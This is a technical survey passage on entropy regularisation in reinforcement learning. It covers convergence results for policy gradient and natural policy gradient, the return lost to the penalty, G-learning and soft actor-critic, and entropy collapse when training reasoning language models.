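A3C, a 2016 algorithm by Mnih and colleagues, adds a plain entropy bonus and so belongs with dual averaging. At each gradient step, it weights each state's entropy by how often the current policy visits that state, and treats those weights as fixed. Neu and colleagues object that this objective loses the convexity of the penalised linear programme, so the learner may settle at a bad local optimum. They also object that the objective changes between steps because the weights change, so gradient ascent may never converge. They write that they "believe the algorithm does not converge", which is weaker than a proof. They propose following the gradient of the true penalised return instead, including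 the policy's effect on how often it visits each state.

Neu and colleagues compared algorithms of both families on a grid. The agent moves in four directions, and a move succeeds with probability 0.9. Marked cells give rewards of 5, 50 or 200, with the larger rewards farther from the start, and hitting a wall gives −0.1. Reaching a marked cell or hitting a wall sends the agent back to a starting cell. The agent had to estimate the transition probabilities from experience, over 500 iterations of 500 samples each. They repeated the experiment 20 times for each value of η.

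With strong regularisation, no algorithm reached even the intermediate reward. With very weak regularisation, the algorithms settled on the intermediate reward too early. In between, most of them occasionally found the route to the reward of 200. The exception was value iteration with a fixed temperature and a fixed uniform reference, which did not find it at any setting.

The A3C-style objective did about as well as the version with a convergence guarantee, and both did slightly better than the mirror descent variants, so the theoretical flaw made little difference on this grid. The experiment is weak evidence for the first view, because an agent that missed the reward of 200 may have been stuck on a flat part of the objective or may have lacked data about the part of the grid where that reward lies. Neu and colleagues state that their framework gives no statistical justification for entropy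 regularisation.

### Convergence rates for policy gradient

An algorithm converges linearly when each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining error, so that the error falls exponentially. Convergence at a rate of 1/t, where t is the number of steps, is much slower, since each further decimal digit of accuracy takes ten times as many steps.

Mei and colleagues proved that policy gradient without entropy converges at the rate 1/t and no faster. For a single state with K actions, a uniform start and a learning rate of 0.4, the shortfall from the best reward after t updates is at most 5K²/t and, for large t, at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards. For the machine, the shortfall is about 0.16 after 10 updates, 0.014 after 100 and 0.0013 after 1,000.

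With an entropy bonus, gradient ascent provably converges linearly to the softmax policy. The bonus speeds up convergence by changing how steep the objective is near its top. A small gradient step improves the objective roughly in proportion to the square of the slope. Without entropy, the lower bound on the slope is proportional to the remaining error e, which gives an improvement of order e², which shrinks faster than the error. With entropy, the lower bound is proportional to √e, so the improvement is proportional to e and each step removes a fixed fraction of the error.

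These lower bounds on the slope, known as Łojasiewicz inequalities, also contain a factor that shrinks when certain actions become improbable. The entropy bonus keeps every action's probability bounded away from zero during learning, so this factor cannot vanish. Strong convexity in the occupancy measure would not have been enough by itself, because the penalised return is not a concave function of the logits, even for a single state.

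For problems with several states, the theorem assumes exact gradients, a separate logit for every state-action pair and a starting distribution that includes every state. The last condition is important. In a problem that Mei and colleagues construct without entropy, the learner gets stuck at a suboptimal policy because the starting distribution leaves out one state. The guarantee therefore assumes the state coverage that an exploring agent would have to achieve for itself. The theorem's formula also gives a tiny learning rate, about 0.00008 for the machine at γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.5.

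An algorithm with a good convergence rate can still be slow if the constant in that rate is very large. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) reports that, without a penalty, softmax policy gradient can take exponential time or longer to reduce the error to a constant level. A penalty based on the logarithms of the action probabilities, which penalises small probabilities more strongly than entropy does, reduces the bound to a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. Practitioners use this penalty less than entropy.

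The penalised learner converges at a linear rate, but to a different policy. At τ = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.4, each update near its optimum, p = 0.881, removes about 4% of the remaining distance in log-odds. The unpenalised learner passes 0.881 after 14 updates and keeps improving, so on this problem entropy speeds up convergence but not the rise in reward.

The penalty helps more when the learner starts with most of its probability on a poor action, as in the three-action example. Mei and colleagues suggest using the penalty for a first phase and then switching it off. By the end of the first phase the best action is also the most probable, so the second phase starts from a good policy. But their bound on the length of the first phase grows like exp(1/τ), a factor of about 22,000 at τ = 0.1.

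Some researchers who treat entropy as an optimisation aid admit that this view is "somewhat conflicting" with the usual explanation, that entropy encourages exploration. Entropy regularisation does make the agent try more actions, but the extra randomness does not depend on what the agent has yet to learn.

### Natural policy gradient

Natural policy gradient rescales the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. This cancels the troublesome factor π(a). Without entropy, the update for softmax policies is the mirror descent update, apart from the scale of η. Cen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, study the version with entropy:

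π_new(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s)^(1 − ητ/(1−γ)) · exp(η Q(s, a)/(1 − γ))

Here Q is the soft action value of the old policy. The exponent on π_old is less than 1, which pulls the old policy towards the uniform one, so the step in effect penalises distance from both. At the largest step size the theory allows, η = (1 − γ)/τ, the exponent is zero and the old policy affects the new one only through Q. This case is soft policy iteration.

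Cen and colleagues prove that, with a table of logits and exact values, the error in the soft action values falls in proportion to (1 − ητ)^t. If the machine runs for a single step (γ = 0), then at η = 0.4 and τ = 0.5 each update removes 20% of the remaining distance in log-odds, compared with 4% for plain policy gradient. At η = 2, a single update reaches the softmax policy. In a general problem, each update with the largest allowed step multiplies the error by γ. At γ = 0.9, 66 updates reduce the error a thousandfold, regardless of the temperature or the number of states. Once the policy is close enough to the optimum, convergence becomes quadratic, and each update roughly doubles the number of correct digits.

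Cen and colleagues point out that, for plain policy gradient with entropy regularisation, the theory of the time had not ruled out constants that grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

If the estimated action values are wrong by at most δ, the error of natural policy gradient still falls linearly until it reaches a floor proportional to δ. With the largest step, that floor is at most 2γδ/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.9, an estimation error of 0.01 could leave an error of up to 1.8, on a scale where unpenalised values run from 0 to 10. Approximate policy iteration without entropy has a matching guarantee.

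It is less clear than it seemed in 2020 how much of the speed comes from entropy. Ordinary policy iteration, which has no entropy term, already matches the factor γ. For unpenalised natural policy gradient with a fixed step size, Cen and colleagues had a bound of order 1/t for comparison. Müller and Cayci have since shown that this method's error also falls exponentially, like exp(−Δηt), and that the rate is tight up to polynomial factors. Here Δ is an exponent that depends on the problem. When they include the error left by the penalty, the total error of the entropy-regularised method falls exponentially only in the square root of the number of updates, so at a fixed step size the guarantee without entropy is eventually better.

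The entropy penalty gives a convergence rate that does not depend on the gap between the actions' values. Suppose running the machine fast is worth only 0.01 more than running it slow. At τ = 0.5 the penalised learner converges as quickly as before, but to p = 0.505, which is nearly a coin toss. For it to converge to choosing "fast" 95% of the time, the temperature must fall to 0.0034. With η = 1, the unpenalised learner reaches 95% after about 294 updates. By then, the penalised learner at this lower temperature has covered 63% of the distance to 95% in log-odds. In this problem, the penalised learner converged quickly at τ = 0.5 because its target was easier to reach.

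### Beyond one parameter per action

Large problems have too many state-action pairs for a table of logits, so a common compromise is to compute each logit as a weighted sum of fixed features and learn only the weights. *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) proves that the method converges at a linear rate in this case, until the error reaches a floor that depends on how well the features fit. The result requires conditions on the features and on how well the visited states cover the relevant ones. Entropy regularisation helps by keeping the probability of every action away from zero.

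Results for plain policy gradient took longer to prove. In *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs*, Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026) prove a linear convergence rate for continuous states and actions when the learner follows the exact gradient in continuous time rather than in discrete steps. They assume that the features can represent the soft action values of every policy exactly, up to a constant in each state, and acknowledge that this will not always hold in practice.

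In their proof, the penalised objective keeps improving and the rewards are bounded, so the weights stay bounded if the KL penalty grows without limit as they grow. This keeps the gradient from vanishing too early. Whether the penalty grows this way depends on the features: it does for trigonometric functions, but not for the piecewise-linear "hat" functions used in numerical analysis. Even when the proof applies, the convergence rate depends on the initial weights, as it did in the 2020 result for the tabular case.

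## Entropy as a barrier, and the return it costs

At any positive temperature, the softmax policy that a penalised learner converges to earns less than the best policy. Whether the easier problem is worth solving depends on the size of this loss. The loss depends on how the penalty behaves as an action's probability approaches zero, where entropy also acts like a barrier.

### The constraint that entropy guards

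The only constraints in the linear programme over occupancy measures are the balance equations and the requirement that no entry is negative. In a state the agent visits, an entry reaches zero when the policy stops choosing the corresponding action, so the second constraint means that action probabilities cannot be negative. Weed (2018), in *An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming*, notes that the entropy penalty enforces this constraint by itself. A solver can therefore drop the inequalities and keep only the equations.

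Entropy does this through its unbounded slope alone. A log barrier on the action probabilities, −log p − log(1 − p), has an unbounded value as well. For the machine without its cost limit, the two compare as follows:

| Probability of "fast" | Negative entropy | Its slope | Log barrier | Its slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.325 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 8.9 |
| 0.99 | −0.056 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 99 |
| 0.999 | −0.008 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 999 |

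At the penalised optimum, τ times the slope of the penalty equals the reward gap of 1, so at τ = 0.1 the slope must be 10. The slope of negative entropy reaches 10 only at p = 0.99995, whereas the slope of the log barrier reaches it at p = 0.91. The regularisation error, meaning the unpenalised return the agent gives up, is about 0.00005 with entropy and 0.09 with the log barrier. Near p = 1, the slope of negative entropy is about log[1/(1 − p)], so its error is about exp(−1/τ). The slope of the log barrier is about 1/(1 − p), so its error is about τ.

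Müller and Cayci place both penalties in a family where the penalty on a probability x has second derivative x^(−σ), with σ = 1 for entropy and σ = 2 for the log barrier. For any σ above 1, they prove that the error shrinks like τ^(1/(σ−1)), with upper and lower bounds of the same order. At σ = 1.5 the penalty is −4 times the sum of the square roots of the probabilities. Like entropy, it has a finite value and an infinite slope at zero, but its error shrinks only like τ², and at τ = 0.1 it lowers the machine's return by 0.028. A finite value at zero is therefore not enough to make the error exponentially small.

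Entropy is also poorly suited to interior-point methods, the algorithms that normally use barriers. These methods rely on Newton's method, which approximates a function by a quadratic and works well only if the curvature does not change too abruptly. Self-concordance, the usual requirement, says that the absolute value of the third derivative, divided by the second derivative raised to the power 3/2, must be at most 2. For −log x, this ratio is exactly 2. For x log x, it is 1/√x, which is 10 at x = 0.01 and 100 at x = 0.0001. Weed calls the entropy penalty a poor barrier function for this reason.

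The log barrier, however, has an advantage early in learning. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, write it as the KL divergence from the uniform policy to the agent's policy, the reverse of the entropy penalty's direction. They describe entropy as "far less aggressive" in penalising small probabilities, since the entropy of a choice among n actions is always between 0 and log n.

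When an action is rare, the log barrier has a much larger gradient than the entropy bonus. Suppose a learner runs the machine fast with probability p = 0.0001. Both terms push the logit of "fast" up, but per unit of weight, the gradient with respect to that logit is almost 1 for the log barrier and only 0.0009 for the entropy bonus. The entropy gradient is small because it contains the factor π(a), which also shrinks the gradient of the return.

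Agarwal and colleagues use this property to rule out the plateaus that trap plain policy gradient. Wherever the gradient of the barrier-penalised objective is close enough to zero, every action with a non-negative advantage has a probability of at least 1/(2n), so a learner cannot stall while neglecting a good action. The polynomial bound in the previous section follows from this, but it is loose. For the machine at γ = 0.9, with returns between 0 and 10, the bound is 128 billion updates to come within 0.1 of the best return. The weight on the barrier must also shrink in proportion to the error allowed. They left open whether entropy could give a polynomial bound of the same kind, and conjectured that it might not. The barrier reliably frees a stuck learner, but it lowers the final return more than entropy does.

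### An error at most proportional to the temperature

A simple argument bounds the error for any penalty that is never negative and is finite at some optimal policy. Let D(π) be the average KL divergence of π from the reference policy, π* an optimal policy without the penalty and π_τ the penalised optimum. Then:

R(π*) − τ D(π*) ≤ R(π_τ) − τ D(π_τ)

R(π_τ) − τ D(π_τ) ≤ R(π_τ)

R(π*) − R(π_τ) ≤ τ D(π*)

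The first line holds because π_τ maximises the penalised return, and the second because D is never negative. Combining them gives the third. With a uniform reference over n actions, D(π*) is at most log n, so for the machine, which has two actions, the loss in return is at most τ log 2. At τ = 0.1 this bound is 0.069, about 1,500 times the actual error. The bound does not apply to the log barrier, because that penalty is infinite at p = 1, and the log barrier's error of 0.09 exceeds it.

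Müller and Cayci point out that the argument uses neither the structure of the rewards nor the particular form of the penalty. Its bound must therefore hold for the least favourable rewards. With two actions whose rewards differ by g, the error is g/(1 + exp(g/τ)). The error is small when g is small, because the worse action is nearly as good, and when g is large, because the agent rarely takes the worse action. The largest error, about 0.28τ, occurs when g is about 1.28τ. A bound that does not depend on the reward gap can therefore improve only the constant multiplying τ.

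With infinitely many actions, the error can stay proportional to τ even for a single fixed reward function. Suppose the machine has a speed dial running from 0 to 1 instead of two buttons, and the reward equals the setting. With a uniform reference, the penalised optimum at τ = 0.1 has an average setting of 0.90, so the error is about τ. The agent always puts some probability on settings slightly below the maximum because no gap separates the best setting from the others. Weed, crediting Rigollet, notes that the slow rate is tight for an infinite-dimensional version of the linear programme.

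### The central path

For finitely many states and actions, Müller and Cayci prove that the error is much smaller by following the penalised optimum as the temperature τ falls. Let t = 1/τ. The optimum is the reference policy at t = 0, and the penalty weakens as t grows. The curve of penalised optima is called the central path.

At the optimum for a given t, the slope of the penalty equals t times the slope of the return in every direction that preserves the balance equations. The return is linear in the occupancy measure, so its slope in each direction is fixed, and the slope of the penalty must grow at a constant rate as t increases. The more sharply the penalty curves, the less the occupancy measure has to move to produce this growth.

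This is a gradient flow, a continuous version of gradient ascent on the unpenalised return. The curvature of the penalty defines how the length of a step is measured. For the machine, the slope condition is log[p/(1 − p)] = t, and differentiating it with respect to t gives dp/dt = p(1 − p).

Translated back into policies, the flow is

dπ_t(a|s)/dt = π_t(a|s) · A(s, a)

where A is the advantage under the current policy, without the factor 1 − γ. This is the continuous-time limit of natural policy gradient with no entropy term. The mirror descent updates in the previous section took the machine through 0.731, 0.881 and 0.953 at a step size of 1, and these are the penalised optima at temperatures of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. With several states, the match is exact only in the limit of small steps.

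Stopping the unpenalised flow at time t gives the same policy as solving the penalised problem at temperature τ = 1/t. The flow therefore passes through the softmax policy for τ = 0.1 at t = 10, on its way to the optimum. This weakens the case for entropy as an aid to optimisation, at least with exact gradients.

### Why the error falls exponentially

The flow equation gives the rate at which bad actions disappear. Dividing it by π_t(a|s) shows that log π_t(a|s) grows at a rate equal to the action's current advantage. The bound proportional to τ limits the gap between current and optimal values, so the current advantage is at most A*(s, a) + c/t. Here A* is the advantage under an optimal policy, and c is at most log n/(1 − γ) for a uniform reference.

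Let Δ be the smallest amount by which a suboptimal action falls short of the best action in its state, counting later rewards. Every suboptimal action then has A* ≤ −Δ, and adding up the growth rate from time 1 to time t gives

log π_t(a|s) ≤ −Δ(t − 1) + c log t

The probability of a suboptimal action is therefore at most a constant times τ^(−c) exp(−Δ/τ). Müller and Cayci obtain the same exponential rate for the regularisation error and prove a lower bound with the same exponent, so the estimate is sharp up to factors polynomial in 1/τ.

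These factors can be large. For the machine, Δ is 1 and the actual error is about exp(−1/τ). But at γ = 0.9, c is 6.9, and the proven upper bound exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, unless τ is below about 0.037. The theorem establishes how fast the error eventually shrinks as τ approaches 0, but its bound is too loose to estimate the error well at a moderate temperature.

Δ is tiny when some state has two actions that are almost equally good. If running fast is worth only 0.01 more than running slow, Δ is 0.01, and at τ = 0.1 the agent still runs the machine slow 47.5% of the time. The loss is only about 0.005, because running slow gives up just 0.01. Actions that are exactly tied do not affect Δ.

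The exponential result has a longer history in linear programming. Weed reports that Cominetti and San Martín proved exponential convergence in 1994, but without usable constants. Weed's theorem supplies them for any linear programme with a bounded feasible region, using the gap in the objective between the best corners and the next best. Weed calls this gap "quite brittle", since a single almost-optimal corner can shrink it. A corollary treats every corner within ε of the optimum as optimal, uses the next larger gap, and adds ε to the error. For example, with rewards of 1, 0.99 and 0 and ε = 0.01, the gap rises from 0.01 to 0.99.

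When Weed's theorem is applied to occupancy measures, the entropy is the joint entropy of state-action pairs, and the gap is a difference in average return between whole policies. Suppose the agent spends 1% of its time in a certain state and loses 1 unit of reward each time it takes the wrong action there. The gap is then only 0.01. Müller and Cayci base their penalty on policy entropy instead, and their Δ stays at 1 because the frequency of visits to the state scales both the lost reward and the penalty there.

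Weed's theorem also shows that, for one state with n actions, the exponential decline begins only once the temperature falls to about Δ/(1 + log n). In the earlier example of one action worth 1 among a thousand worth nothing, this threshold is 0.126. The agent chooses the good action 13% of the time at τ = 0.2 and 96% of the time at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.05 it chooses one of the others only about twice in a million steps. Weed proves that the delay is unavoidable in examples of this kind.

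### Where the path ends

When several policies are optimal, lowering the temperature selects one of them. The first line of the earlier proof holds for every optimal policy, and π_τ cannot have a higher return than any of them, so its divergence D(π_τ) cannot exceed theirs. The path therefore ends at the optimal policy with the smallest average divergence from the reference, which Müller and Cayci call the generalised maximum entropy optimal policy. With a uniform reference, this is the optimal policy with the highest policy entropy.

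One of their theorems describes this policy as choosing uniformly among the best actions in each state. This is correct when there is only one state, but *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can fail when actions lead to different states.

Suppose a lobby has two doors, each leading to a room where the agent presses one of two buttons and the task ends. In room A both buttons give a reward of 1, while in room B only one does. Both doors are optimal. But an agent in room B has to depart from the uniform reference to get the reward, which at low temperatures lowers the room's soft value by about τ log 2. At γ = 0.9, the soft values of the two doors therefore differ by about 0.9τ log 2. The softmax formula divides this difference by τ, which cancels the temperature, so the probability of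 entering room A approaches 65% as the temperature falls to zero.

Jhaveri and colleagues obtain the uniform choice with two temperatures. They compute the soft action values at a temperature σ and apply the softmax formula at a higher temperature τ, with σ/τ shrinking to zero as both fall. With σ = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, the agent enters room A 52% of the time. The resulting policies converge to the reference policy restricted to the best actions, although they are not optimal for the penalised problem at any stage.

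With continuous actions, lowering the temperature may not lead to an optimal policy. If the speed dial gives a reward of 1 at exactly 0.5 and 0 elsewhere, a uniform reference gives that setting zero probability, so the soft value is 0 at every temperature. Jhaveri and colleagues say that even in less contrived problems, it is unclear whether the penalised optimal policies converge as the temperature approaches zero.

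### Lowering the temperature during training

A lower temperature reduces the regularisation error but slows convergence to the penalised optimum. Weed describes the same trade-off in optimal transport, the problem of moving material between places at the lowest cost. In Cuturi's 2013 experiments, an entropy penalty let a simple algorithm solve the problem up to 10,000 times faster, but the advantage shrank as the temperature fell.

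Müller and Cayci work out the balance for natural policy gradient with entropy. After k updates with step size η, the regularisation error is about exp(−Δ/τ), and the error from incomplete convergence is at most about exp(−ητk/2). The two are equal when

τ = √(2Δ/(ηk))

and the total error is then about exp(−√(Δηk/2)), apart from polynomial factors.

For example, with Δ = 1, η = 0.1 and 2,000 updates, the formula gives τ = 0.1 and an exponential factor of exp(−10), or 0.00005. Halving the temperature would take four times as many updates. Earlier analyses, which used the bound proportional to τ, gave a total error of order log k/(ηk), or 0.038 here. The new bound improves on this for large k, but without entropy the exponential factor after the same 2,000 updates is much smaller, at exp(−200).

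The formula sets one temperature for the whole run and depends on Δ, which the designer usually can't know without first solving the problem. If the designer instead makes τ proportional to 1/√k, the error still falls exponentially in √k, though the constant in the exponent may be worse.

Other methods lower the temperature as they run. Müller and Cayci cite a scheme that lowers it exponentially while increasing the step size, with error falling like γ^k. Unpenalised mirror descent reaches the same rate, which is the best possible for such methods. In these results, lowering the temperature removes the loss of return caused by the penalty, but convergence is no faster than without a penalty.

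With the machine's reward gap of 1, lowering the entropy weight from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the operator's return by only 0.00005 but, at a fixed step size, roughly doubles the number of updates needed.

### The cost limit

Suppose the machine's cost limit of 0.4 applies again. The expected cost equals p, and with plain entropy

p = 1/(1 + exp(−1/τ))

This is above 0.5 at every finite temperature and approaches 0.5 only as τ tends to infinity. An operator who follows the entropy-penalised optimum therefore breaks the limit at any temperature. At p = 0.4, the entropy bonus and the reward both push p upwards.

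Penalising small probabilities more aggressively, with a log barrier on the action probabilities, does not help. The log barrier is also symmetrical around p = 0.5, so its optimum stays above 0.5 too. Both penalties keep the agent from ruling out any action, including the unsafe one. Even if the two speeds earned the same reward, the entropy-penalised operator would choose p = 0.5, although always running slow would incur no cost.

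A high enough temperature can meet a looser limit by accident. If the limit were 0.6, any temperature above 2.47 would do. But for a given limit, this threshold depends only on the reward, not on how much the limit matters to the operator. Doubling both would raise the threshold to 4.93, even though the cost of running fast is the same.

A cautious reference policy helps only while the penalty is strong. If the reference runs the machine fast one time in ten, the central path starts at p = 0.1, well within the limit of 0.4. It crosses that limit when the temperature falls to 0.56 and then continues towards p = 1. Lowering the temperature to recover return therefore takes the operator out of the safe region, and the penalty works the same way on both sides of the limit.

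If a solver imposes p ≤ 0.4 as a separate condition, the entropy-penalised optimum is exactly 0.4 at every temperature. The condition alone enforces the limit, and entropy leaves no margin below it. To keep policies strictly inside a cost limit, a method needs a term that depends on the cost, such as the barrier that Milosevic and colleagues add to the KL divergence in the C-TRPO algorithm.

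## The case that entropy makes exploration better and safer

Most convergence results so far assume a learner that knows the exact value of every action. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to estimate those values by trying actions, some of which do damage. On the second view of entropy, the penalty keeps such an agent trying alternatives while its estimates are poor and makes it careful while it learns.

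### Why the best-looking action is overrated

Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning action values from experience, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state-action pair. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it moves the estimate part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, b), where the maximum is over the next action b. Even if every estimate is right on average, the maximum is too high on average, because the action that looks best is often one whose value is overestimated. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize.

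Suppose each estimate for the machine is too high or too low by 1, with equal probability. The estimate for "fast" is then 2 or 0, and the estimate for "slow" is 1 or −1. The larger estimate in the four combinations is 2, 2, 1 and 0, which averages 1.25, although the better action is worth only 1. If more data halves the errors to 0.5, "fast" never looks worse than "slow" and the bias disappears.

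Fox and colleagues argue that noise does most harm when it is about as large as the gap between two actions' values. If the gap is much larger, the learner still picks the right action, and if it is much smaller, picking the wrong one makes little difference. But overestimation can spread, because overrating a state makes the actions that lead to it look better than they are. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal-Difference Value Estimation via Uncertainty-Guided Soft Updates*, attribute the problem to unfamiliar states, where the estimates are least reliable.

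### G-learning

Fox and colleagues' remedy, G-learning, replaces the maximum with the soft value. (They write in costs, so their maximum is a minimum and the bias has the opposite sign.) The estimate G(s, a) moves towards

r + γ τ log Σ_b π₀(b|s′) exp(G(s′, b)/τ)

where π₀ is a fixed reference policy, uniform in their experiments. At a high temperature the soft value is close to the average over actions, which does not favour lucky errors. At a low temperature it is close to the maximum.

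With errors of 1 in the machine's estimates, the soft value averages 1.25 as τ approaches 0, 0.95 at τ = 0.5 and 0.80 at τ = 1, and it approaches 0.5 as τ grows. The true value is 1, so the estimate is too high at low temperatures and too low at high ones, and the bias is zero at about τ = 0.39. Fox and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that an unbiased temperature always exists. The proof does not give that temperature, which depends on the noise. With errors of 0.5, for example, the unbiased temperature for the machine is 0.

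The penalty should therefore weaken as data accumulates. Fox and colleagues increase 1/τ in proportion to the number of updates, and choose the rate by trying several values in short preliminary runs. This schedule gives every state the same temperature at a given time, even if the agent has visited some states thousands of times and others hardly at all.

They tested G-learning on an 8 × 8 grid with walls, where the agent sometimes slid to a neighbouring square after its move. In one version each step cost exactly 1. In the other two the costs were noisy, with standard deviations of 2 and 4. Over 250,000 updates and 100 runs, G-learning beat Q-learning and four other algorithms in both noisy versions, on the bias of its values, their average error and the quality of the learned policy. One of the four, which always updated towards the value of random behaviour, also beat Q-learning at first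 but later fell behind because it was converging to the wrong values.

In these grid tests, the experimenters drew every state and action at random, whatever the algorithm had learned. G-learning did better by making better use of the data. The result supports the second view only in part, because the penalty improved early estimates but could not have improved exploration.

### The cliff

In a further test, the agent can choose where to go. It crosses a grid from the lower left corner to the lower right, and the bottom row between those corners is a cliff. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and a fall carries a penalty of 5 and sends the agent back to the start. Under a rule called ε-greedy exploration, the agent takes a random action with probability 0.1 and otherwise takes the action that looks best.

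Q-learning soon finds the shortest route, which runs along the edge. It calculates values as if the agent will always take the best action from then on, which is false while the agent is exploring. If the random moves are spread evenly over four directions, each step along the edge carries a 2.5% chance of a fall, and a ten-step walk ends in a fall about 22% of the time. Expected SARSA learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including its random moves, so it learns to stay back from the edge.

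G-learning kept even farther from the edge than Expected SARSA, and its values converged faster than those of either other method. The temperature fell very slowly in this test and was still 4 after 250,000 steps, so the penalty was strong throughout. As the temperature approaches zero, G-learning becomes Q-learning and loses the incentive to avoid the edge.

A simplified path shows where the caution comes from. At each step the agent has two actions, one that continues along the path and one that is fatal. Suppose the fatal action is worse by 5, counting everything that follows. Under the softmax policy the agent takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(5/τ)):

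| Temperature τ | Chance of a slip per step | Chance of surviving 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.0045% | 99.5% |

The soft value of the path reflects these future slips. With a uniform reference and τ = 1, each step along it lowers the soft value by 0.69 compared with a step on a wide path where both actions are harmless. If every step has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, the agent will walk up to 68 extra steps to use a wide path instead of 100 steps of the narrow one. At τ = 0.5 it will walk up to 34. An agent that expects to act perfectly would take no extra steps.

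But only 0.03 of the 0.69 is the expected loss from slipping. The rest is the KL penalty for choosing the same action nearly every time. Fox and colleagues explain their own result this way. Near the cliff the agent must rule out downward moves, which incurs a large penalty, whereas far from it random moves do little harm. The penalty also explains why G-learning can be more cautious than Expected SARSA, which would count only the loss from slips. On the simplified path, with a random action one time in ten, that loss is 0.25 per step and justifies a detour of up to 25 steps.

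One weakness is that the entropy-penalised agent avoids places that demand precision almost regardless of how bad a mistake there would be. By the same arithmetic, if the fatal action is worse by 50, Expected SARSA's detour grows to 250 steps, but the entropy-penalised agent's grows only from 68 to 69, because the KL penalty for a choice between two actions cannot exceed τ log 2.

### Soft actor-critic

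Soft actor-critic applies soft values to continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot's joints. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, introduced the algorithm, and the same group extended it in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018). One neural network, the critic, estimates the soft action values. After each step it moves its estimate towards

r + γ [Q(s′, a′) − τ log π(a′|s′)]

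where a′ is an action drawn from the current policy. A second network, the actor, outputs a Gaussian distribution over actions, and training brings this distribution as close as it can to the softmax policy for the critic's values. The critic can learn from old steps stored in memory, so the robot needs fewer new ones.

Haarnoja and colleagues say that the entropy term makes the agent explore widely while giving up on clearly bad actions. Suppose three actions have values of 1, 0.9 and −5. At τ = 0.5, the softmax policy chooses the first two 55% and 45% of the time and the third about three times in a million. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 chooses the second and third actions 3.3% of the time each. This is probably the best argument for entropy as a way to explore, but it depends on the agent's value estimates already being roughly right. Until the agent has learned that the third action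 is ruinous, the agent tries it as readily as the others.

The original algorithm needed a hand-picked temperature for each task, and a poor choice could ruin performance. The extended version fixes a minimum for the average entropy instead and maximises return subject to that constraint. The temperature becomes the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint, and after each update it changes by

step size × (minimum entropy − current entropy)

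so it rises when the policy is too predictable and falls when it is more random than it needs to be.

For the machine, a minimum entropy of 0.325 caps p at 0.9. The corresponding temperature is 1/log 9, or 0.455. At an initial temperature of τ = 0.1, the operator runs the machine fast almost every time, so the entropy is below the minimum and the temperature rises. Starting from τ = 1, the entropy is 0.58, which is above the minimum, so the temperature falls. If both rewards double, the temperature settles at 0.91 and p is still 0.9, so the designer no longer has to match the temperature to the scale of the rewards.

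The constraint applies to entropy averaged over states, so the policy can be nearly deterministic where one action is clearly best and more random elsewhere. The designer still has to choose the minimum entropy, and the usual choice has little to do with the task. *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022), for example, bases it on the number of action dimensions, as is common. The duality argument behind the temperature update assumes convexity, which neural networks lack, but Haarnoja and colleagues found that the update worked in practice.

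On simulated robots, soft actor-critic matched other algorithms on easy tasks and beat them by a wide margin on hard ones. The automatic temperature did about as well as one tuned separately for each task. DDPG, an earlier algorithm with a deterministic policy, made no progress on a simulated humanoid. Haarnoja and colleagues also trained a real four-legged robot to walk in about two hours, over roughly 400 attempts. It had practised only on flat ground, yet it could walk on a slope, push through wooden blocks and step down stairs.

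Haarnoja and colleagues credit entropy for this robustness, but they did not train a comparison robot without it. The simulated comparisons do not isolate entropy either, because the algorithms also differ in other ways. Soft actor-critic, for example, trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates to counter the same upward bias that G-learning addresses.

The robot fell during learning, and people had to reset it. The precautions against its most common failures were extra penalties in the reward for pitching too far and for stretching its front legs underneath itself. Fast learning limited the number of falls, which matters because repeated falls would eventually break the robot.

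### Entropy collapse in language models

Much of the recent work on entropy and exploration concerns language models that learn to reason. The model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model receives a reward when a program confirms that its final answer to a maths or coding problem is correct.

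Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters with no entropy or KL penalty. The policy entropy collapsed in every case. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the improvement in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. Accuracy R followed the entropy H closely:

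R = −a exp(H) + b

with constants a and b that depended on the model and the data. When the entropy runs out, at H = 0, accuracy can rise no higher than b − a. From the first 36 steps of training, Cui and colleagues could predict the final accuracy of one family of models to within about 0.5 percentage points in maths and 1.9 in coding. They caution that the formula may not be universal, since other researchers have seen different patterns with other models and training data.

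They trace the collapse to a covariance. Under natural policy gradient, the change in entropy at each step is approximately

−η × covariance of log π(a|s) and A(s, a)

where η is the step size. Entropy falls when the actions that the policy already prefers are also the better ones. For the machine, the covariance is 0.20 at p = 0.9, so learning lowers the entropy. At p = 0.1 it is −0.20, and learning raises the entropy, because the better action is still the rare one. A pretrained language model is more often like the first case, since it already tends to prefer good tokens. A few tokens account for most of the effect: in one model, the covariance averaged 5.65 over the top 0.02% of tokens and 0.003 over all of them.

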